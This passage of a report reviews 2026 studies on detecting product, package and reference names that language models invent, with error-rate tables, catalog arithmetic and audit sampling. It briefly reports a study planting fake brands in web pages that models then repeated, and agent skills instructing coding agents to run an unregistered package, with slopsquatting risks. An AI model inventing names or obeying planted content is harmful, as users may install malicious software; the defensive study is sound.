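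Partial lists can still save work if a catalog builder uses them only to confirm products. An entry that matches an app store listing in name, maker and purpose can stay, and every other entry goes to a web search. But it would be a mistake to restrict the model to names on a partial list, as *PackMonitor* does with a complete one, because the model couldn't name real products that the list lacks. Finding such products is usually the reason for asking a model.

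## What search changes in trials on software names and other entities

Researchers have tested web search on software projects, academic references and facts in long texts, but apparently not on whether commercial products exist. Search usually helped a great deal, though how much depended on whether the system actually searched and on what it was looking for.

### Finding a software project by its name

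On GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, a project's address is the owner's name followed by the project's name, as in bytedance/ui-tars-desktop. Users tend to remember only the project's name, so when they ask a coding assistant to *clone* (download a copy of) a project, the assistant has to supply the owner's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it supplies the right one.

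The researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without any tools. They asked each model to write the download command for ten projects from 2025 that were popular at the time, and for five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. They repeated every request 100 times per model and looked up the addresses on GitHub. The models gave a wrong address in 92.4 percent of cases for the recent projects and 0.9 percent for the old ones.

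Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, because the only recent projects that a model got right were older than its knowledge cutoff. But the old projects were also better known. Each had more than 180,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. Models might do as badly on an obscure project from 2015 as on a new one, and the trial didn't include any obscure old projects.

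Asking the same question again would not have exposed all of these errors. Vibe Kanban is a BloopAI project, but Claude Opus 4.5 credited it to Anthropic, the model's own developer, in all 100 answers. In 9 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model gave the same wrong address in at least 90 percent of its answers.

The researchers then tested coding assistants that can search the web. In one experiment they sent 1,500 requests for five recent projects to Cursor CLI, a command-line assistant, and 1,381 of the replies contained a usable address. Of these addresses, 877 of 939 (93.4 percent) were right when the assistant had searched first, compared with 4 of 442 (0.9 percent) when it had not. In a test of Google's Gemini CLI with ten recent projects, 53 of 60 addresses were right after a search, and none of 227 were right without one.

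### Searches that never happened

Cursor CLI skipped the search in 32 percent of the runs that produced an address. Whether it searched depended on the model behind it and on small changes in wording. The table shows four of the nine wordings that Spira and colleagues tried for librepods, a project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They ran each combination 20 times.

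| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clone librepods" | searched 94%, wrong 6% | searched 0%, wrong 100% | searched 94%, wrong 6% |
| "I need to clone librepods" | searched 79%, wrong 26% | searched 45%, wrong 65% | searched 100%, wrong 0% |
| "what's the git clone command for librepods" | searched 100%, wrong 0% | searched 100%, wrong 0% | searched 100%, wrong 5% |
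| "print a shell command to clone librepods" | searched 10%, wrong 90% | searched 80%, wrong 20% | searched 0%, wrong 100% |

Only the direct question kept errors at 5 percent or less for all three models. Results for the other wordings varied widely between models, so a catalog builder who tests a prompt on one model can't assume that another will search when given the same prompt. Checking the search record of every reply is safer than relying on the wording.

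The results also depended on the version of the assistant. Using Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI searched in 5 to 15 percent of runs on librepods and gave a wrong address in 65 to 75 percent. When asked to "clone librepods", the April version searched in about 95 percent of runs and gave a wrong address in about 6 percent.

### How far the repository results carry over

In the study by Spira and colleagues, the assistants chose when to search, so the runs with and without a search also differ in model, wording and project. Even so, search probably explains most of the gap. Without tools, the models were wrong about recent projects more than nine times in ten, so few of the 877 correct answers are likely to have come from memory. The change between versions of Cursor CLI also supports this, although the update may have altered other things. It is less clear how well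 a search would have worked in the runs where the assistant skipped it.

Search would also help less with a list of famous products. The models already gave the right addresses for the old projects without it, so it could hardly have improved those answers. Search would help most with the new and little-known products in a catalog.

Search did not resolve names that more than one project uses. When told to clone a project called antigravity-manager, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still gave a wrong address in 55 percent of runs. The direct question, which worked well for librepods, also led to wrong addresses in 47 to 55 percent of runs, depending on the model. Judging by these rates, this project accounts for most of the 62 errors that followed a search. The 93.4 percent therefore averages near-perfect results for distinctive names with poor results for an ambiguous one. Results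 would be worse for a catalog with many ambiguous names, such as "Slicer".

A search can also miss a real product because of language. Spira and colleagues looked up three add-ons for AI assistants by their English names in the add-on marketplace's own search. All three have documentation in Chinese, and none appeared among the first ten results. A general search engine might do better, but a catalog builder who searches only in English could miss real products.

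The trial differs from an existence check mainly because every project in it was real. Its results show how often an assistant finds something that exists, but they are only a rough guide to how many real products a check might wrongly remove, because a checker that lands on the wrong page may still correctly conclude that the product exists. The trial did not measure how often a check would catch invented products, since the researchers never asked for a project that they had invented. An assistant given such a name might report that it found nothing or return a real project with a similar name.

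Spira and colleagues also demonstrated that attackers could exploit wrong addresses to harm the users of these assistants.

### The same questions with and without search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, came closer to a controlled comparison by putting the same questions to two models with web search turned off and then on. Some questions were about programming, including requests for lists, such as five Scala libraries for a particular task. Another model with web search checked the answers to these for packages and functions that do not exist. Other questions were about scientific research and required the models to cite a source for each claim. The researchers checked whether each source existed as described and supported the claim.

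| Share with an error | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming answers with an invented package or function | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Research claims with a false or misdescribed source | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Research claims that the source does not support | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

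Search removed about four fifths of the false sources for both models. This may be the most encouraging result for catalogs, because an academic work, like a product, has a specific name, known makers and usually its own web page. Unlike a published work, though, a product may change its name or go by several.

In the programming results, search halved the errors of GPT-5.2 but did not help Claude Opus 4.5, whose errors rose slightly, which could be due to chance. Invented functions were more common than invented packages, and a search for a package may not show every function it contains. The figures therefore provide little evidence about how search affects package names alone.

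Fan and colleagues also compared three automatic checkers with the agreed verdicts of two people on more than 120 research claims. The checkers matched the people in 94 to 98 percent of cases on whether the source was real and correctly described, but in only 82 to 88 percent on whether it supported the claim. The weakest checker on both questions was SAFE, an older method that reads only the short extracts on a search results page. An extract can leave out the relevant passage or seem to support a false claim. SAFE still matched the people in 94 percent of cases on the first question, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. The claims came from only ten answers, all to research questions, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

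### Searches that confirm the wrong thing

Models can still give invented names after a successful web search. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models and coding agents to recommend *skills*, small bundles of written instructions that teach an agent a task. Developers publish these skills in online registries. The researchers gave nearly all the systems a web search tool and counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the registries or on GitHub.

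Of the different names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended, 49.4 percent were invented. One invented name in the study was file-system-operations. A search for it returns many pages because file system operations are a real subject, but none shows that anyone has published a skill with that name. Other invented skill names, such as visual-studio-code, were names of real software.

This is weaker evidence against search than it appears. Yuan and colleagues did not run any model both with and without search. For questions taken from online forums, they told the models to search if unsure, so the models may have given some names without looking them up. Most of the models were also trained before the format for skills appeared in December 2025. GPT-5.4-mini invented only 6.5 percent of the names it gave, but it recommended nothing for more than half of the requests.

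Giving models real names to choose from worked much better. For each request, the researchers retrieved the ten most relevant skills from an index and told four smaller models to choose only from those. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8 to 3.2 percent. Even then, no model named the right skill more than 16 percent of the time, so the models often chose real skills that were wrong for the request.

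Commercial software has no such index, and many products have descriptive names. If a model invents a product called "DICOM Image Converter", a search will find pages about converting DICOM images and perhaps several real converters. The check should keep the entry only if a page presents a product with that name. The instruction to the checking model could state this, since a model asked only "Does this exist?" might confirm the subject instead of the product.

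### Checking names and facts in long texts

Obeso and colleagues report how many errors a search-based check catches and how many correct items it flags by mistake, which the repository trial does not. They needed a large set of labeled examples to train the detectors described earlier. Labeling them by hand would have taken too long, so they had Claude 4 Sonnet do it with web search.

The labeling model received a question and another model's long answer. It had to pick out the names, dates, numbers and references, search for each and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Sometimes it labeled words that did not appear in the answer, so the researchers discarded any label whose text they could not match to the answer.

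They treated "Insufficient Information" as a sign of hallucination. This is reasonable for training a cautious detector, but in a catalog it would remove real products with little online coverage. The instructions also required each item to be correct in its sentence as well as to exist, so a real person credited with the wrong discovery counted as an error. In a catalog, the check would give the same flag to VoxelLume Viewer and to Slack listed under Microsoft.

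In one test of the labels, a human annotator agreed with the model on 84 percent of 50 items. With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71 and 92 percent. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is right, because the person and the model both relied on web search and could have missed the same things.

A second test used planted errors. The researchers had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation, so that the labeling model could not just recognize the text. A model then inserted subtle errors, such as a wrong date, a wrong number or a quotation credited to the wrong person. Across 100 passages with 904 planted errors, the check caught 729, or 80.6 percent. It also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items.

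The labeling model flagged all 729 planted errors in the items it picked out. It missed the other 175 because it never picked out the items that contained them. A catalog is already divided into entries, so a check that goes through them one by one would avoid this kind of miss, which suggests it would catch more than the 80.6 percent caught here.

Other differences, however, may make products harder to check than facts from Wikipedia. A search can find the Wikipedia page that contradicts a wrong date, but it is unlikely to find a page stating that an invented product does not exist. Obeso and colleagues warn that their test may be easier than real cases because Wikipedia's subjects are well documented. Good documentation also makes correct facts easier to confirm. The check still wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of correct facts from Wikipedia, so it might wrongly flag a larger share of the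 niche products in a catalog, at least if it treats missing information as a fault. On the other hand, confirming that a product exists requires less than confirming a detail about it, as the results of Fan and colleagues on academic sources suggest.

In the repository trial, Spira and colleagues tested real things with the right kind of name but included no invented ones. In the labeling test, Obeso and colleagues included errors, but most were wrong details about real things. Neither study measured how often a search exposes a plausible name as invented.

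### Detectors trained on search results

Obeso and colleagues also trained a detector on about 25,000 labeled answers to do part of the checking without searching. As a model writes, the detector scores each token, and the highest score within a name or date becomes the score for the whole item.

On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for *semantic entropy*. Semantic entropy has the model continue the text ten times from the point just before an item, groups the continuations by meaning and measures how much they differ. When each method is set to wrongly flag 10 percent of the supported items, the detector catches 72 percent of the hallucinated ones and semantic entropy catches 39 percent.

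Those percentages measure agreement with the search-based labels, which are sometimes wrong. Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4 as the labeler changed the AUC by only about 0.01, so the result depends little on which of the two models did the searching, though both could make the same mistakes.

Detectors trained on one model's answers worked almost as well on another's, with AUC usually falling by only 0.02 to 0.04. A catalog builder who uses a commercial model and cannot see its internal activity could therefore pass the finished list through an openly available model with a detector attached, and search first for the products with the highest scores. However, Obeso and colleagues did not test product lists, and the detector still misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated items at that setting. They consider it too unreliable for practical use on its own.

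### Trials on commercial products

Several studies from 2026 concern commercial products, but they measure things other than whether models invent them. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) used requests for cars, laptops, headphones, computer hardware and software, including 2,445 software requests from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They examined whether models' recommendations met the user's needs and matched what people had suggested. A model can do badly on both measures while naming only real products.

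Part of their work shows how hard it is to check commercial products even with good records. They took 3,129 car recommendations and used government data and manufacturers' specifications to check whether each car had the drivetrain or transmission the user required. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 did not. The other 2,739 were mostly impossible to settle or needed separate treatment, often because the answer did not identify the exact version of the car. Software also comes in editions and versions, so a check may confirm a product's name without establishing which version the entry refers to.

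*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audits product recommendations by AI systems. It records which products an answer names and in what order, and counts different versions as separate products. A list compiled this way could be a good starting point for checking whether the products exist.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), researchers planted fake brands in the web pages that the models read. Each of the 12 models named a fake brand in at least 13.3 percent of the tests. When the models read the original pages, none of 275 answers named one. This shows that a model can take a false name from its search results, but the study did not measure how often a model would reject a false name that another model had put in a list.

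## Missed inventions and wrong removals at catalog scale

A check can judge most entries correctly and still remove more real products than invented ones, because most entries in a catalog are real. The prevalence *h*, the catch rate *r* and the wrong-removal rate *f* determine the size of the damage.

### What a check leaves behind

A catalog of N entries contains hN inventions. The check misses a share 1 − r of them, so h(1 − r)N stay in the list. Of the (1 − h)N real products, it keeps (1 − h)(1 − f)N. The share of inventions in the cleaned list is therefore

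h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

This example assumes a catalog of 16,600 entries, the size of the one Aggarwal and colleagues built, of which 5 percent are invented. They report neither error rate for their check, so the example uses r = 0.806 and f = 0.158 from the planted-error test of Obeso and colleagues. That test mostly concerned wrong details about real things, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but can't show what happened to the actual catalog.

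The list starts with 830 invented products and 15,770 real ones. The check removes 669 of the invented products and misses 161. It also removes about 2,490 real products, so nearly four out of five removed entries are real. The share of invented products in the list falls from 5 percent to 1.2 percent.

The table varies the prevalence and the wrong-removal rate while keeping the catch rate at 0.806.

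| Prevalence | Wrong-removal rate | Inventions left | Their share of the cleaned list | Real products lost | Share of removals that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.8% | 64 | 0.5% | 2,570 | 91% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 161 | 1.2% | 2,490 | 79% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 322 | 2.5% | 2,360 | 64% |
| 5% | 3% | 161 | 1.0% | 470 | 41% |
| 5% | 40% | 161 | 1.7% | 6,310 | 90% |

Raising the wrong-removal rate from 3 to 40 percent hardly changes the share of inventions in the cleaned list, but it removes thirteen times as many real products. Someone who inspects only the cleaned list will therefore not notice that a check removes far too many real products. The rarer the inventions are, the larger the share of removals that are mistakes.

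Whether such a check is worth running depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the main example, the check removes 3.7 real products for every invented one, so deleting everything it flags makes sense only if an invented entry does more than 3.7 times as much harm as a missing real one. That may well be true for a coding agent that installs software unattended, but probably not for someone surveying a market.

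*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) measured all of these quantities in one small case, using a language model to extract the legal sources cited in 50 court judgments. Of the 264 extracted citations, 31 (11.7 percent) were hallucinated. A filter removed 29 of these, a catch rate of 94 percent, and 7 of the 233 valid citations, a wrong-removal rate of 3 percent. That left 2 inventions among 228 entries (0.9 percent). Both rates are far better than the borrowed figures, but an extracted citation can be compared with the judgment it came from, while a catalog entry has no such source text.

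### Reference checkers that reject real papers

The best measurements of existence checks come from academic references, because invented references have reached published papers and conferences now screen for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared 13 checkers on 1,119 references. Of these, 513 were real, mostly papers from five machine learning conferences, and 606 were faulty. Twelve checkers were language models judging from memory. The thirteenth looked up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper.

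The wrong-removal rates ranged from 4.3 to 70.2 percent. The last two columns of the table apply the rates of some of these checkers, and of two that used databases, to the example catalog of 830 inventions and 15,770 real products.

| Checker | Catch rate | Wrong-removal rate | Inventions left | Real products lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 649 | 680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 435 | 790 |
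| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 78 | 2,430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 70 | 2,540 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 135 | 6,480 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 74 | 11,070 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 27 | 7,540 |
| Two-stage check with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 8 | 580 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 caught about the same share of faulty references, but DeepSeek would wrongly remove more than four times as many real products from the catalog. Catch rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a checker.

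Giving GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference raised both its catch rate and its wrong-removal rate. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stronger. In runs from May 2026, access to a reference-checking program raised Claude's catch rate from 78.1 to 99.0 percent and its wrong-removal rate from 12.7 to 43.1 percent. According to Kim and colleagues, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, even though every database lacks some real papers.

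They tested this explanation by applying different rules to the same search results from three databases. A rule that flagged any paper missing from at least one database rejected 72.9 percent of the real references. A rule that flagged only papers missing from all three rejected 4.9 percent. The share of faulty references caught also fell, from 83.5 to 25.1 percent, because many of them combined a real title with the wrong authors or conference, and a title search still found the paper.

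That loss matters less for a catalog, where a real product listed with the wrong maker needs correcting, not removing. The stricter rule, which removes an entry only if several different kinds of search all come back empty, therefore seems the better model for products. A search that fails to run must not count as empty. During the tests, a fourth database refused the team's requests, and a checker that treated each refusal as "no record found" would have flagged real papers.

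The wrong-removal rate also depends heavily on the list's contents. GPT-5.1 with the reference-checking program rejected 47.0 percent of the real references in the main test. On a separate set of references that ChatGPT had written, the same combination rejected only 4.5 percent of the real ones and caught 97.5 percent of the faulty ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the databases' good coverage of the real works in that set, which were journal articles.

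The separate set also suggests that better models could make checking harder. Judging from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94 percent of the faulty references written by GPT-3.5 but only 58 percent of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer works outright than GPT-3.5 and made subtler changes to real ones.

### New papers and the two-stage remedy

Most of the models wrongly flagged far more of the recent papers than of the older ones. Kim and colleagues added 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, wrongly flagged 75.9 percent of them, including 99.3 percent of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data end eleven months later, flagged 41.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 12.0 and 7.3 percent, about the same rates as for older papers, though they may have seen some of these papers in training.

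The researchers' prompt told the models to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than their training data, which helped some models more than others. GPT-5.1 then wrongly accused none of the references it judged, but it declined to judge 94 percent of the recent set and 53 percent of an older one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, declining to judge 49 percent of the recent references and 9 percent of the older ones.

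These models worked from memory, so web search should prevent many wrong removals of new entries. It won't prevent all of them, because databases can take weeks or months to add a new paper. A product released last month may also be hard to find if few pages mention it yet.

Kim and colleagues propose a two-stage check. A program with fixed rules, bibtex-updater, compares each reference with several databases and decides the clear cases. It passes the uncertain ones to a language model, which can run up to five lookups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the check caught 99.0 percent of the faulty references and rejected 3.7 percent of the real ones. The team developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper bound on performance.

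The method works because its fixed rules use databases to confirm nearly every real paper before the model checks the rest. The program accepted 498 references on its own, nearly as many as the 513 real ones in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the 237 uncertain references. It accepted 2, rejected 151 and left 84 undecided, which the table's scoring counts as faulty. A first stage built from app stores and software directories would confirm a smaller share of real products. If the model then accepted as few of the remaining products as it did references here, the catalog would lose many real products.

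### Artificial errors and real ones

Most of the faulty references in that comparison were artificial, and the rates in the main example also came from planted errors. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on both artificial and real errors. One test set combined 3,586 real references with 2,500 that the researchers had corrupted or invented. The other came from actual manuscripts and contained 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones.

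| Checker | Catch rate, artificial | Catch rate, real | Wrong-removal rate, artificial | Wrong-removal rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| The researchers' search system | 97.1% | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 rejected no correct references in the artificial set, but rejected 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected a smaller share in the real set than in the artificial one, and Gemini 3 Pro's share hardly changed. Shi and colleagues see the results from the two sets as consistent, but for two of these three models the artificial set poorly predicted the wrong-removal rate, which determines how many real entries a catalog loses.

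The researchers' own system held up best. It searches Google, reads the top pages and compares each part of the reference with what it finds. If that fails, it looks for the official record on sites such as Google Scholar before rejecting the reference. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, still fell from 0.959 to 0.838.

Most of that fall comes from the mix of references. Faulty references made up 41 percent of the artificial set but only 14 percent of the real one, so false alarms would have been a larger share of the flags even if their rate had stayed the same. With the artificial set's error rates and the real set's mix, the F1 score would have been about 0.88, and only the drop below that reflects worse performance.

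With the system's error rates on real references, the example catalog would keep about 40 inventions, or 0.3 percent of the cleaned list, and lose about 810 real products. This result is more hopeful than the one from the borrowed rates, and it comes from a check that actually searches the web. But the same researchers built the system and the test, and papers are easier to look up than products.

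Other tools did much worse in a small independent test. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five reference checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. RefChecker missed only 1 of the 33 problematic references but flagged 36 real ones, while HalluCiteChecker missed 15 problematic references and flagged 20 real ones. The causes included errors in extracting references from PDF files, sensitivity to formatting and gaps in the databases. A catalog has a separate field for each name, so it avoids the extraction errors, but the database gaps are likely to be worse for products.

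### Real entries among the rejects

A rejected entry may be real even after a search of several databases. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten models write references in four academic fields and looked up 69,557 of them in three databases. To validate the method, another model with web search examined 225 references. It judged as real all 75 with a confirmed match, 71 of the 75 with a probable match, and 8 of the 75 supposed inventions (10.7 percent). Because the sample is small, the true share of supposed inventions that are real could be from about 5 to 20 percent.

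This figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, not the wrong-removal rate. About 42 percent of the references in the audit lacked a confirmed match. If 10.7 percent of those were real, the check rejected roughly 7 percent of all real references. The true rate is probably higher, because the probable matches also lacked confirmation. At a 7 percent wrong-removal rate, a check would remove about 1,100 real products from the example catalog. Even if it also caught all 830 inventions, more than half of its removals would be mistakes.

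All ten models produced more unconfirmed references when Naser asked for recent works than when he asked for classic ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Models may invent recent works more often, but the databases may also lack some that exist. Of the works that at least three models named, 95.6 percent were real, so agreement between models was a useful sign that a work existed. Churilov's results on packages are a reason for caution, since the models he tested often invented the same packages.

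Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, faced the problem of real entries among the rejects on a much larger scale when they checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search failed to match 4.9 percent of the references. They then used a model to exclude items that were not academic references, such as news articles, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search lowered it to 1.54 percent, and a Google Scholar search confirmed that some of the remaining references were real.

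Zhao and colleagues counted only some of the remaining unmatched references as invented. Some references had failed to match even before people began using language models to write papers, and that share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers took it as the ordinary error rate of their method, counted only the later excess as hallucination, and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across four collections of papers. The method can't identify which references are invented, and it assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common for other reasons.

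A catalog builder can use the same idea by running the check on a list of products known to be real, such as a trade directory from 2021. The share it rejects there is an estimate of f. In the catalog itself, the check removes a share hr + (1 − h)f of the entries, so

h = (share removed − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the check removes 10 percent of the catalog and 6 percent of the directory, and catches 90 percent of inventions. Inventions then make up 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8 percent, of the catalog. If the directory lists better-known products than the catalog does, this method underestimates the wrong-removal rate f and overestimates the number of inventions.

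Products that no longer exist need to be treated separately from invented ones, and research on web links suggests how to identify them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links that models had cited as sources and looked up each dead one in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link with an archived copy had once worked, and one without had probably never existed. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1 percent of all links were dead and 3.5 percent were dead with no archived copy, so about two thirds of the dead links had once worked. None of GPT-4.1's dead links had an archived copy.

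An archived product page could show that a product is discontinued rather than invented. A missing page is weaker evidence that the product was invented, because the archive is incomplete.

Rao and colleagues also built a tool that models can use to check their own links. It left 10 to 20 percent of the links in the final answers undecided, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 undecided links in a real browser, 89 percent led to pages that were live or blocked only to programs. Deleting every undecided link would have removed mostly real pages. Business software is often behind similar barriers, so a catalog builder can expect many real products among the unresolved entries.

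Strict rules about evidence can enlarge that group. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a collection of encyclopedia articles written by language models, 28.2 percent of what the paper calls "frontier" subjects had no usable web evidence under strict source standards. Some of these subjects may be invented, but the paper warns that the standards favor well-documented things. A product catalog that accepted only independent reviews would have the same bias. It would lose fewer niche products if it also accepted makers' manuals and download pages.

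### How far papers resemble products

Papers and products are most alike in how wrong removals happen. In both cases, a search may fail to find a real item because it is new, obscure or listed under a slightly different name, so the advice to combine several searches should carry over well to products.

The error rates for papers apply less well to products. A few databases cover most of the papers in a field, while products have no comparable record and change their names more often. This suggests that more real products would be wrongly removed. But a commercial product is more likely than an obscure paper to have its own page that a simple search will find.

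The tests of reference checkers also count a real paper with the wrong authors or year as an error. Catching such an error requires comparing details, whereas a product check only has to decide whether the product exists. Invented products may therefore be easier to catch than the average faulty reference, unless their names are so generic that a search finds pages about something similar. For widely used products with distinctive names, a wrong-removal rate near the best search system's 5 percent seems plausible. For niche products, the 15.8 percent in the main example may be too low.

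### Products that never made the list

A check can only remove entries, so it can't add a product the model missed. Hallak and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur in lists of consumer products. They took requests from Reddit and asked Llama-70B for three lists of 20 plausible products each. After merging the lists, they looked for the products that other Reddit users named in their replies. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of those products appeared.

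| Product | Among the first 10 names | Among the first 40 names |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 85.8% | 95.5% |
| Cars | 59.6% | 76.6% |
| Headphones | 49.0% | 57.1% |

For 57 percent of the headphone requests, the model's 40 names included at least one product from the replies. For other models, this share ranged from 49 to 76 percent. All six models did better on laptops than on headphones.

One match was enough for a request to count as covered, so the lists may have lacked many other products that users had named. But the comparison also makes the lists look worse than they were. Some recorded names were fragments, such as "Hyundai has", and a model may have left out a product because it didn't suit the request. The study did not measure this for software, and a catalog prompt asks for widely used products rather than ones that suit one person.

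A model can leave out a product that it has information about. In 69 car requests, Llama-70B left out the car that the researchers were looking for. In 28 of them, reading the request still made the model more likely to produce that car's name, but not likely enough for the car to appear in the list. Asking for more names, or asking in different ways, might recover some of the missing products. Longer lists also tend to contain more inventions near the end, so a builder should extend the list before checking it.

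Omissions and wrong removals add up. If a model lists 80 percent of the real products in a field and the check wrongly removes 15.8 percent of those, the finished catalog contains only 67 percent of the field. A builder cannot find the missing products by inspecting the catalog alone, but could draw 100 products at random from an independent source, such as the exhibitor list of a trade fair, and count how many the catalog contains before and after the check.

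### Auditing a catalog by hand

An audit needs random samples of both the kept and the removed entries. A sample of removals alone shows how many were mistakes, but not how many inventions the check missed. Kim and colleagues point out this gap in a large audit of biomedical papers, whose validation measured how often flagged references were actually invented but not how many invented references went undetected.

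The usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share the builder expects to find and d is the acceptable margin of error, at 95 percent confidence. In the main example, about 1.2 percent of the kept entries are inventions. Measuring that share to within one percentage point takes about 455 entries, and to within half a point about 1,820. About 79 percent of the removed entries are real, and measuring that to within five points takes about 255.

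If the builder labels 455 kept entries and finds 5 inventions, then labels 255 removed entries and finds 201 real products, scaling these rates to all 13,439 kept and 3,161 removed entries gives about 150 missed inventions and 2,490 lost products. The wrong-removal rate is then 15.8 percent, with a margin of error from about 15 to 17 percent.

The estimated catch rate is 82 percent, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 91 percent because the estimate depends on only five inventions in the sample. Even if a sample of 300 kept entries contained no inventions, they could still make up as much as 1 percent of the list, or about 130 entries.

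Planting made-up names in the catalog and counting how many the check removes would give a more precise catch rate for less work. But that rate could overstate how well the check catches real inventions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the artificial errors and 78 percent of the real ones. Planted names are useful for comparing two versions of a check, but the hand-labeled sample is a better guide to how many invented products remain in the list.

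The person labeling the entries should not see the check's verdict and should have more ways to decide than the check had, such as searching in other languages, looking at archived pages or writing to the maker. They should also be able to answer "cannot tell". The builder can then calculate the results twice, counting the doubtful entries first as real and then as invented, to see how much those entries change them. Two people should label at least some of the same entries, since even careful labels contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues audited their own test and found 27 supposedly faulty references that were real.

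If a builder samples extra entries from groups where errors are most likely, such as narrow categories or recent products, they need to weight the results by each group's share of the catalog. Otherwise the extra entries will make the whole list look worse than it is.

The results apply only to the version of the check that produced the list. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's wrong-removal rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Even with the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2 percent of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September. At those rates, a catalog with 15,770 real products would lose about 1,140 of them in May and about 2,430 in September.

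## When an invented name has been registered by someone else

Suppose chatbots keep recommending VoxelLume Viewer, the invented product from the first section. A stranger notices, buys a matching web address and puts up a download page. A search-grounded check will then find a page for a product with this exact name, and the entry will pass. The verdict is correct, because a program called VoxelLume Viewer now exists. But the program didn't exist when the model wrote the list, and its author may have built it to steal passwords.

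There seems to be no documented case of someone registering an invented name for commercial desktop software. There are cases among packages, where registering a name is free. Churilov points out that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload.

### Typing errors and model inventions

*Squatting* means registering a name because people or models are likely to ask for it by mistake. In the older kind, *typosquatting*, the squatter picks a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype the package's name. The newer kind, *slopsquatting*, relies on names that models invent. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah,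 Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026).

Typosquats and slopsquats call for different defences. A program can spot many typosquats by comparing each new name with the names of popular packages. This misses most slopsquats that resemble no real name, and the package study of 2024 found that such names are common. A model can also give the same invented name to everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a typing error is usually made by one person. The two kinds overlap, though, because models also invent names one character away from a real one.

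Registries already block some invented names. Churilov compiled a list of names that all five of his models had invented, and sent an early version to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. PyPI's prohibited names and spelling rules left 41 of the more than a hundred Python names open to registration. Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

### A name that spread without a package

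The npm name react-codeshift appeared in hundreds of places before anyone registered a package under it. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces the name to October 17, 2025, when a GitHub project added 47 skills written by a language model. At least two of them contained instructions for coding agents to download and run react-codeshift. The name combines those of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

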